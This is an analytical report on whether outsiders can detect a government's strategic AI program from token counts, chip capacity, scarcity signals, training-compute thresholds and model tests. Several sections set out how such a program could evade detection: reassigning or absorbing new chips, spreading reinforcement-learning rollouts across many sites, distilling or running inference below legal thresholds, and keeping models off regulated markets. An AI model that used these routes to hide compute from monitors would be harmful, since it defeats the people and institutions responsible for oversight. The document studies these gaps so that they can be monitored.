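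Likewise, an analyst who knows only how much a single customer spends can't tell how many tokens it bought. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. With the accompanying input included, that buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

Prices also change over time. The Chinese average was 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 and has since nearly doubled, following a two-year price war. A company that sold the same number of tokens in both periods would have reported nearly twice as much revenue in the later one.

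Companies can't be earning the average price on most of China's tokens. At 13.46 yuan per million, 500 trillion tokens a day would bring in 6.7 billion yuan a day, or about 2.5 trillion a year. China's entire software industry had revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025, according to 人民日报. In the first three quarters of 2026, that revenue grew by 8.4%, or about 0.9 trillion yuan, and revenue from cloud and big data services grew by 10.2%, according to 央视网. If companies had sold four times as many tokens at twice the price, both revenues would surely have grown much faster.

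The gap has several likely causes. CAICT's average may give an expensive model that few people use as much weight as a cheap one that processes trillions of tokens. Companies usually charge much less for cached input. Many chatbots are free, and a company that uses a model inside its own search engine or shopping app pays nobody for the tokens. According to Interconnects, Google's main AI product was the summaries in its search results, which users don't pay for directly. The 500 trillion figure could also be too high, which would explain part of the gap.

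Subscriptions weaken the connection further. A customer who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in the same revenue whether they ask ten questions or ten thousand. Interconnects expected subscriptions to make money on the average user but lose money on the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to use large inference budgets.

Subsidies can distort revenue in both directions. If a local government pays half of small businesses' bills, the businesses will use more tokens than their own spending suggests, and the provider may record the subsidy as revenue, as other income or not at all. Jiangsu alone lists 61 projects to build "token factories", operation centers and "token supermarkets". A government could also pay a cloud company for strategic work under an ordinary contract, which would look like any other sale.

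A cloud provider's accounts usually combine AI revenue with revenue from storage, databases and other services, and a private company may not have to publish accounts at all. Accounts also record which company made a sale, but the chips it used may be in another country. Chinese models led weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, for 13 weeks up to late July, according to Xinhua. But anyone can run the open models on their own hardware, so many of those tokens may have come from data centers outside China and earned the Chinese developers nothing.

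### Prices and delays as signs of scarcity

A government that took chips away from commercial platforms would leave less capacity for everyone else. Prices would tend to rise and answers would slow down, which outsiders can observe by using the services. CAICT's data for 2026 show that the average price nearly doubled and that the average wait for the first token of a Chinese model's answer rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August 2026.

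Commercial demand can explain all of this. 澎湃新闻 reports that CAICT attributes the longer waits to larger models, longer contexts and more calls. Waits for foreign models also rose. Once a model began to answer, Chinese services delivered 78 tokens a second in August, twice the 2025 average, which is evidence against a general loss of capacity. One platform can run the same open model almost twice as fast as another, so a slow service may just have worse software.

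A state that diverted inference capacity would add to shortages that were already common and widely expected. In July 2026 a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, attracted so many users within days that its developer stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold.

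If demand does outrun supply, token counts will measure how much the country can serve, rather than how much people want to use AI, as they do when chips sit idle. A government that diverted a large share of the chips would then hold the count down. But better software and smaller models would raise it at the same time, so the diversion might only slow its growth slightly.

### A floor without a ceiling

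A country's reported token count sets a minimum for its capacity, because chips must have processed those tokens. For China, CCID's 175 trillion tokens imply a cautious minimum of about 35 exaFLOP/s, or 35,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, assuming models with 10 billion active parameters and the same caching as earlier. CAICT's 500 trillion tokens would raise the minimum to 100,000 H100s. Some of those chips could be abroad. Even the lower estimate is far more than the 570 chips needed for a hypothetical year of 100 cryptographic projects, but both are below the 225,000 needed for a million agents. A better minimum would require knowing which models process the tokens.

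A count of commercial tokens cannot set an upper limit on national inference capacity, because it may omit large uses. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to Epoch AI. If a company runs its own models for such work, it makes no sale, and the tokens appear in national statistics only if the company chooses or is required to report them. A laboratory may also leave out the tokens it uses to test a new model or generate rollouts for training.

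A military or intelligence service has even less reason to report its use. It can download an open model and run it on its own chips without an account, a bill or any contact with the developer. Xinhua reported more than 10 billion total downloads of Chinese open models, so a few more would reveal nothing.

The omitted part could be as large as the published total. If each of a million agents writes 50 tokens a second and reads 50 for every one it writes, together they would process about 220 trillion tokens a day, more than CCID's figure for all of China. With good caching, they would need only about a tenth of the country's reported computing capacity, if that capacity is measured in 16-bit operations. The program could run at this scale on government-owned chips without adding to the published token count or to any company's revenue.

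If the government bought the same work from a commercial provider, both totals would include it but wouldn't identify it as the government's. A smaller project would barely change either total. The AES attack used a billion output tokens over about a week. Even if it read 50 tokens for each one it wrote, that is about one part in 10,000 of a single day's count by CAICT's figure. Like the output of a single site, the count does not reveal the budget for each task.

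## Finding a strategic program inside a growing commercial load

A strategic program that shares chips with commercial customers may change a country's total load by only a few percent. The total may have grown by more than that since analysts last estimated it, and their estimate could be off by several times that amount. The government may also take chips from other users, leaving the total unchanged.

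### Programs measured in days of growth

One way to judge a program's size is to work out how long ordinary growth takes to add the same amount of load:

days of growth = days in the period × ln(1 + program's share) ÷ ln(growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the program's share is its size divided by the rest of the load, and the growth factor is how many times larger the total becomes over the period. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, a program that increases the load by 5% adds as much as about 19 days of growth.

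| Measure | Growth | Time to grow 5% |
|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold in a year | 19 days |
| China's official AI computing capacity, to June 2026 | 2.8-fold in a year | 17 days |
| China's tokens, March to June 2026, higher count | 3.6-fold in three months | 3 to 4 days |
| China's tokens, March to June 2026, lower count | 1.25-fold in three months | 20 days |

The higher June token count probably covers more services than the March count, so 17 to 20 days is a safer estimate for China than three or four.

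The hypothetical year of 100 cryptographic projects would use an average of 570 chips, equivalent to two to five hours of growth in China's official computing capacity, depending on the number format behind the official figure. A million agents with good caching would use the equivalent of five to ten weeks of growth.

The comparison is similar for spending. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that China's capital spending on AI will double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 225 megawatts for a million agents would cost about $6.8 billion to build, or 5% of the year's total.

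Growth varies, which can hide a sudden 5% step that would stand out if growth were perfectly steady. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. A single supplier can also change the total. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That increase was more than four times what the million agents need.

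Forecasts become less certain with time. Suppose an analyst expects capacity to grow 2.6-fold a year, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3 to 2.9. After six months, the expected total is uncertain by about 6% in either direction, which is enough to hide the 5% program.

### Why agent capacity outpaced chips

Counting chips in H100-equivalents also misses some of the growth in what those chips can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a 5% program equals only 12 days of growth.

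The difference comes from how agents use chips. Agents' long cached histories strain memory and, according to SemiAnalysis, the links between chips, which have to move the stored results to wherever the next turn runs. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Newer systems have improved greatly in both memory and communication.

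Nvidia reported that, in a benchmark with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rack of 72 GB300 chips ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a system of older H200 chips. Epoch AI's power figures imply that the newer chips provide less than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt. Nvidia sells both systems and was reporting its best result, so the typical gain is probably smaller. But a state that replaced its old chips with such racks could still run many more agents without drawing more power.

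The world figure may not apply to China, which has had limited access to Nvidia's newest chips. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. So the 4.6-fold growth mostly reflects what American companies bought.

### How often an alert would be right

Suppose analysts watch 1,000 companies and sites, and 1% of them run a strategic program. An indicator detects 80% of the programs and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. It flags 8 of the 10 programs and 99 of the 990 ordinary cases, so only 8 of its 107 alerts, or about 7%, are correct. To make half of the alerts correct, analysts would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.8%.

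Combining indicators helps if they are independent. With a second indicator of the same quality, a case that sets off both has a 39% chance of being a program. With a third, a case that sets off all three has an 84% chance. But slow answers, usage limits and high prices can all result from the same shortage of chips. Once an analyst knows about the shortage, the second and third indicators add little.

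Other evidence can also make an alert more useful. If a reliable source had already raised the chance of a program at one site from 1% to 20%, the same alert would raise it to 67%.

Existing estimates of total capacity are too imprecise to detect a small program 80% of the time. OpenAI is unusually easy to study because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. Even so, Epoch AI's 90% range for the company's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% on either side of its middle estimate.

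Suppose an analyst could measure a whole country's load that well, with normally distributed errors, and set an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate. A program that added 5% to the load would set it off only 17% of the time. If the analyst had put the chance of such a program at 1%, an alarm would raise it to only 1.7%. At the same false-alarm rate, a program would have to add about 32% to the load to be detected 80% of the time. Detecting 80% of programs that added 5% would require reducing the margin of error from 25% to about 4%.

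Comparing two estimates made in the same way would remove only some of the error. For example, the time it takes to install chips can change from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million, or 25% fewer, if it takes two.

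### Capacity a state already has

The number of chips a government could reassign depends on how developers divide them between customers and research. The best public evidence on this division is Epoch AI's estimates for five American companies.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | How the capacity is divided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | About half for research and training, half for inference |
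| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Just under half of Google's running AI chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Most 2025 spending went to research and training |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | About half of Meta's running AI chips; the rest mainly recommend posts and advertisements |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Breakdown unknown; rented out one large site in 2026 |

The figures for Google and Meta are partly guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share between a third and two-thirds, and calls its range for Meta "vibe-sy".

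The half of OpenAI's compute used for research is roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. A million agents would need a quarter of that, and customers would not notice if the agents ran on chips taken from research. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, so the company could probably do this without interrupting its largest training runs. Its researchers would have fewer chips for testing new ideas, and later models might be delayed.

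Developers can't reassign all the computing capacity they use. Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may have no operational control over those chips. Leaving out this capacity could change Epoch's estimates by 10 to 25%. Contracts may also limit what a company can do with rented chips. A government with power over the cloud companies could get around both limits by giving orders to the chips' owners.

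Commercial companies already transfer capacity on this scale. Epoch AI reported that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has more than enough chips for a million agents. Such a transfer requires no construction or new chips, and a list of chip owners would not show it.

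If a country divided its chips equally between customers and research, a program that took 5% of the country's chips, all from the customers' half, would cut customers' supply by 10%. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, ordinary growth would restore that supply in about 40 days.

The government could avoid even that cut by claiming some of the new chips as they arrived. Suppose capacity grows from 100 to 260 units in a year, and the program has 5% of it, or 13 units, at the end. The program would have taken 8% of the new chips, and everyone else's capacity would still have grown from 100 to 247 units.

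### What China's shortage looked like

If a government took chips from customers, AI providers might raise prices, answer more slowly, or limit usage. Taking chips from research might delay new models. China had all of these signs in 2026, but commercial demand can account for them.

Moonshot stopped taking new Kimi K3 subscribers in July because demand surged and compute was short, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. In November, DeepSeek began to restrict free users of its app and website. Some got a notice after less than two hours that the servers were busy and they had reached their daily limit. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) also reported that DeepSeek had cut the maximum length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations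 after a week of inactivity, or three days for some users.

DeepSeek didn't announce or explain the new limits. An industry insider told Yicai Global that the company may have to choose between training models, serving paying customers and offering free chat. Users suspected instead that DeepSeek was preparing to charge for its app, and a developer had found code for managing quotas on the company's website. DeepSeek might truthfully have shown users the same notice if the government had taken some of its chips.

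The best evidence for the commercial explanation is the popularity of DeepSeek's models. In the week ending November 15, V4.1 Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens through OpenRouter, more than any other model, though other companies may have hosted part of that traffic. Limits on free users would be more suspicious if paid traffic were also falling, but even then, customers might have moved to a competitor.

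Prices moved in both directions during the shortage. In June, Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that a price war was deepening and that analysts expected further cuts because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Two months later, Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* that leading developers were raising prices to earn more sustainable returns on their investments. Zhou (2026) reported in *The Price of Intelligence* that by November some Chinese laboratories had cut prices by as much as 99% within six months, while at least one was betting on premium prices. CAICT's average, meanwhile, had nearly doubled. Companies set prices partly to win customers, so a change in one company's price is weak evidence of how many chips are free.

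Delayed launches are similarly weak evidence because they have several possible causes. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reported in November that Chinese laboratories were updating their models more slowly under compute constraints and looking to applications and agent software for growth. Diverting research chips could also slow updates, as could a technical problem unrelated to compute.

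Response times are no clearer, since CAICT found longer waits but faster writing.

American customers experienced some of the same problems. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic reduced quotas during peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. By May 2026, the hourly rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers growth at OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

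Commercial growth can produce such a shortage quickly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that token demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, if demand started equal to supply, it would exceed supply by 5% in about 17 days. Customers would then face the same shortfall as if demand had still matched supply and a government had taken roughly 5% of the chips.

### When a program would stand out

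A program is easiest to find when it takes a large share of a country's chips for long enough to affect supply across successive estimates. This is more likely in a country with few chips. If a country had 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a program of 100,000 agents with good caching would use 11% of them. That is below the 32% threshold calculated above, but analysts could perhaps trace most of the chips in such a country one purchase at a time. The 570 chips for cryptographic projects would be 0.3% of the country's chips.

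A strategic program is also easier to find when total capacity grows more slowly. If capacity grew 30% a year instead of 2.6-fold, a program equal to 5% of capacity would match more than two months of growth. Rhodium Group expects China's AI investment to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. That would be a slower rise than the doubling in 2026, but the spending would still add chips rapidly.

Signs of scarcity are stronger evidence of a government program when commercial demand is weak. Suppose that in a shortage, 90% of providers that lost chips to the government would limit their users, but so would 70% of the rest. New limits would then raise a 1% chance of a program to only 1.3%. If demand were weak, perhaps 50% of the affected providers and 5% of the others would impose limits, and new limits would raise the chance to 9%. A company that keeps adding chips after its customers have started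 to leave also deserves attention. But weak demand leaves chips idle, and a government that used only idle chips would cause no scarcity.

A strategic program is easier to detect at a dedicated site than in the national total, because the site's load starts at zero. A 30-megawatt data center on a military base would be conspicuous even if it held less than 2% of the country's chips. Analysts would also have good reason to start with a probability above 1% that its purpose was strategic, though it could be running weapons simulations or training a model.

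The last possibility is a data center with no visible customers, but most AI chips have no well-known user. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, image and video generation, recommendation systems, biology and robotics.

An analyst could instead compare a company's computing capacity with its spending or sales and look for capacity that they don't explain. Even at well-studied companies, this can leave a large amount unexplained. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its power capacity had been in the same proportion to OpenAI's, it would have had 0.8 gigawatts at the end of the year, but OpenAI put the figure at 1.4 in a memo. The unexplained 0.6 gigawatts would be more than twice what a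 million agents need. Epoch AI suggests several ordinary explanations, including growth late in the year, cheaper chips and differences in accounting. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

Companies also have a fast-growing internal load that no customer pays for. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month. From outside, this work would look much like the work of a state's research agents, since both use many tokens and neither has customers.

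## What warning indicators keyed to training runs miss and still catch

Analysts who can't pick a strategic program out of a country's total load can still watch for the training runs that produce new models. Lawmakers use training compute as a trigger for regulation, researchers look for clusters big enough for the largest runs, and forecasters use the size of a rival's biggest run to predict how capable its next model will be. All three methods rely on a link between training compute and capability, which test-time scaling weakens.

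### The indicators as they stand

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, the first legal compute threshold came from US Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California later adopted the same threshold, together with a revenue test, in its AI safety law, SB 53.

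The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models.

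This threshold is still in force, but it dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The EU amended the Act in May to deal with other problems, such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as 10^25. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, and its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

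These rules offer little warning of a model that a foreign government keeps within its own country, because they apply when a developer places a model on the EU market.

A search for large clusters doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it works only for big runs. The table shows what a 90-day run requires if the chips are H100s that reach 40% of their 16-bit peak and draw 1 kilowatt each.

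| Training compute | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW |

If outsiders can find sites of 10 megawatts or more, they can find 90-day training runs above about 3×10^25 FLOP. A 90-day run that barely crosses the EU threshold needs a third of that power, and a developer could keep a larger run below 10 megawatts by spreading it over more months.

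Forecasters estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their utilization and the length of the run, then use past models to guess how capable the new model will be. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out two weaknesses in this method. A model's average error changes quite smoothly with training compute, but compute predicts less well which tasks the model can do. Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result about every nine months, so after 18 months a developer needs only about a quarter as much.

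Estimates of training compute also typically cover only the last pre-training run. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. If the report is right, a forecaster who counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

### Ord's argument and its revision

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in an essay that Forethought published in February 2025 that inference scaling threatened to make training-compute thresholds unworkable. In his example, the 10^24 FLOP model mentioned earlier might match one trained with about 10^27 FLOP (10^26.8 by his 0.7 rule) if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The smaller model is well below both the EU threshold and the old American one, and the larger model is above both.

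Ord expected the problem to appear first on a small number of important tasks, because a developer could afford to multiply inference compute by 100,000 for a few of them. He acknowledged that most methods stopped improving long before that, but thought laboratories were quickly raising the limit. He cited OpenAI's o3, which had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, so some of o3's advantage came from its training.

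Adding inference compute to a training threshold would be difficult. A training threshold covers a model however it is used, but if inference also counted, the same model could be covered for one user and not for another, depending on how much compute each uses to run it.

Ord's revised version, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in October 2025, is milder. He now writes that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds, but that regulators need not abandon them, because the most capable models will probably still need large training runs. He suggests that regulators could set a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, and could rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget.

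In *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Caparelli Piochi argues that developers can reach frontier ability with models below the training-compute threshold, that safety tests run with a fixed amount of inference compute go out of date when users apply more, and that outsiders often can't inspect a model's reasoning. The paper's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training.

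R1 shows that a model trained with less compute than the EU threshold can be among the best. It is weaker evidence that inference compute can replace training compute, because o1 also reasons at length. If both models use extra inference, something else must explain why R1 needed so little training compute.

Caparelli Piochi also warns that the total inference compute of AI agents can far exceed the compute used to train the model. That is true of a popular service but not of a single task, such as the 100-million-token one described earlier, which used 1/300,000 of its model's training compute.

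To close the gaps, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a model allows and test the model at that budget. Companies could do this, but a foreign government would have no reason to. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

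### The reply, and how far substitution goes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has a direct interest in this dispute. Its technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the later stages that refine a model, above 10^23 FLOP. The agreement would also require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla wrote his reply to Ord as a fellow with that team, but the reply doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

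Ruiloba Portilla and Ord agree that offsetting each tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 27 times as much inference compute, but they disagree about how many times a developer can do this. Scores leveled off in Ruiloba Portilla's data, so he concludes that the best performance requires both training and inference compute.

His data can't fully settle this. For each range of token use, he averaged the ten best scores from any model, which shows where the leading group leveled off but not where any one model would stop improving if given more tokens. He also left out repeated attempts, the method best suited to a state with checkable problems. In AISI's tests, newer models kept improving at budgets where many earlier ones had stopped improving.

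Other evidence covers fairly small gaps between models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. It also cites a model with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a new inference method. Neither result comes close to making up for a thousandfold difference in training.

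Extra inference compute therefore seems able to make up for a tenfold difference in training compute on problems with checkable answers, though a thousandfold difference remains speculative. A model trained with just under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP could then do about as well on such problems as one trained with nearly 10^26 FLOP.

The cost per task is unlikely to stop a government. Suppose a task normally takes a million tokens with the 30-billion-parameter example model, and the chips reach 10% of their 16-bit peak and cost $2 an hour.

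| Inference per task | Training it would replace under the 0.7 rule | Cost per task | Tasks a day on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | $0.33 | 1.4 million |
| 27 times normal | 10-fold | $9 | 53,000 |
| 10,000 times normal | about 600-fold | $3,300 | 144 |

Even in the last row, a government could work on 1,000 problems for $3.3 million. If inference could replace that much training, the government would save compute until it had done well over a million tasks, because each uses only 6×10^20 FLOP. The limits are that gains from added inference level off and that the government can do fewer tasks at once. A better-trained model does better on every task, but with 10,000 times the inference per task, the same chips handle 144 tasks a day instead of 1.4 million.

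An analyst who watches only for training runs will miss gains on a small number of valuable problems. A state that wanted the same gain across its whole government would need far more chips, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

### Inference inside a training program

Developers also use inference to train models, so training and inference are not fully separate. They need inference to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning and for distillation, in which they train one model on the output of another, usually stronger, one.

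Generating tokens can take up most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. A model uses 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. If it trains once on every token it generates, inference accounts for a quarter of the operations. But generation uses chips less efficiently than training, so its share of chip time is larger. If chips reach 10% of peak throughput during generation and 40% during training, generation takes 57% of the chip time. If the developer also discards two of every three rollouts before training, the share rises to 80%.

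Developers rarely publish the actual share of reinforcement learning compute that goes to rollouts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, apparently for reinforcement learning spread over many sites, and says it should shift further toward inference. That ratio also puts the inference share at 80%, but it is a single secondhand number and could be very different for another task or model. If it had held for Grok 4, whose reinforcement learning used about half of its training compute, rollouts would have made up about 40% of all its training compute.

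Suppose a state uses 100,000 H100s for reinforcement learning, with 80,000 generating rollouts and 20,000 updating the weights. The 80,000 could be spread across many ordinary data centers, because rollouts don't depend on one another. A search for one linked cluster would find at most 20 megawatts of a 100-megawatt program, and a forecast based on that cluster would count only a fifth of the program's compute. Even if inspectors metered power at a rollout site, they would see the pattern of inference.

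The gain also remains after the extra inference stops. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which started with an untrained network. The network played Go against itself using search, learned to predict the moves the search chose, and then repeated the process with its improved predictions. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

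If the same cycle worked with language models, a state could run a lot of inference for a few months and end up with a model that needed much less of it. In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory had yet done this successfully with a language model and considered that a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla considers the cycle a more serious threat to thresholds than extra inference on finished models, because cheaper inference also makes good training data cheaper. His evidence shows that the conditions for the cycle are in place, but not that anyone is using it.

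The EU's count does include this kind of inference, because the AI Act covers compute used to improve a model before deployment, including compute used to generate synthetic data (model output used for training). But developers have to report only if they mean to sell the model in the EU. As Ord notes, a company could make its best internal model much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

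Distillation can use too little compute to cross any threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100 billion tokens, and a developer trains the 30-billion-parameter model on them once. Generating the tokens takes 2×10^22 FLOP and training takes 1.8×10^22, together less than 1/250 of the EU threshold. At the same chip speeds as before, generation would use about 56,000 chip-hours and training about 12,500. If the larger model belongs to a foreign company that sells access to it, the generation happens in that company's data centers. The smaller model won't match the larger one in everything, but it can improve a lot on the tasks the text covers.

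### What surprised people about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and leading American developers said they were surprised. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot months earlier. What American intelligence agencies knew is classified, so the officials' surprise is only indirect evidence that nobody had warned them.

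V3 was surprising mainly for its training. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model to reason, so most of the 3.5×10^24 FLOP that Caparelli Piochi gives for R1 presumably went into the base model. H100s running at 40% of peak would need 2.4 million chip-hours for that much compute. With 2,000 chips, the run would take seven weeks, draw about 2 megawatts and cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting staff, earlier experiments or failed runs.

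Part of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If V3 had used every parameter for every token, training would have taken about 18 times as much compute, or 6.3×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

R1 added long reasoning. The estimate is that a reasoning model matches an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute. By that estimate, R1 would perform as well on science and mathematics questions as an ordinary model trained with 3.5×10^25 FLOP. Part of that gain came from the training in reasoning and part from the longer answers, and the estimate doesn't separate them.

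None of the training indicators would have given warning of DeepSeek's models. The training run was below both legal thresholds, it could have fit in a building that public researchers would miss, and a capability forecast based on its size would have been too low. Monitoring inference compute would also have failed. The Cipher Brief reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in over 120 countries within days, so the surge in users came after the models were public.

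Most of the signs that The Cipher Brief says analysts could have noticed were about DeepSeek as a company. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of it in 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about it several times, and DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year toward computing costs. These signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, since many Chinese companies must have had similar press and subsidies. They could have justified a closer look at DeepSeek but not a forecast of what V3 or R1 would do.

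### What each indicator catches

Some capability gains need neither a large training run nor much inference compute. Goemans and colleagues describe a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in the fall of 2025, using a model that Anthropic, an American company, had already trained. A government can also give a model secret data, such as undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would, though the effect of a particular secret dataset is hard to predict.

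Large training runs still deserve attention because they raise the limit on what extra inference can do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could break into the simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never could. A state that wants such an ability first will probably need a model near the frontier, and it will have to train one unless it can obtain one from someone else. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would need hundreds of megawatts for months, which gives outsiders time to notice it before the model is ready.

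In the table, "caught late" means the indicator responds only after the state could already be using the new ability. The legal column assumes the developer reports honestly and plans to sell the model in the EU. If a government kept the model to itself, every entry in that column would be "missed".

| Source of the gain | Legal threshold | Search for large clusters | Forecast from the largest run |
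|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^27 FLOP | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Efficient run below 10^25 FLOP, such as DeepSeek V3 | Caught late, if the Commission designates the model | Missed | Missed |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts at many sites | Caught, if the total passes 10^25 FLOP | Missed, unless the cluster that updates the weights is large | Caught late, when the model does better than forecast |
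| Distillation from a stronger model | Caught late, if the Commission designates the model | Missed | Missed |
| Foreign model, downloaded or stolen | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Larger inference budget for a few hundred problems | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Larger inference budgets for a million agents | Missed | Caught if the state builds large new sites, though their purpose is unclear; missed if it reassigns chips | Missed |
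| Better agent software or secret data | Missed | Missed | Missed |

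## Warning from model tests and observed results

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Foreign analysts can download these models, run them with very large amounts of inference compute and measure what a state could do with them, without knowing how many chips the state has. Analysts can also look for a program's results, such as a new kind of cyberattack, or learn about the program from people and documents. Some of these sources give warning much earlier than others.

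### Running a rival's model at 1,000 times the usual budget

The tester first has to make sure the model works as its developer intended. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it ran the weights on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says it reproduced some of the company's published scores to rule out setup errors. Testers who have to use the developer's service show the developer every prompt. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had to be tested this way when Willison described it.

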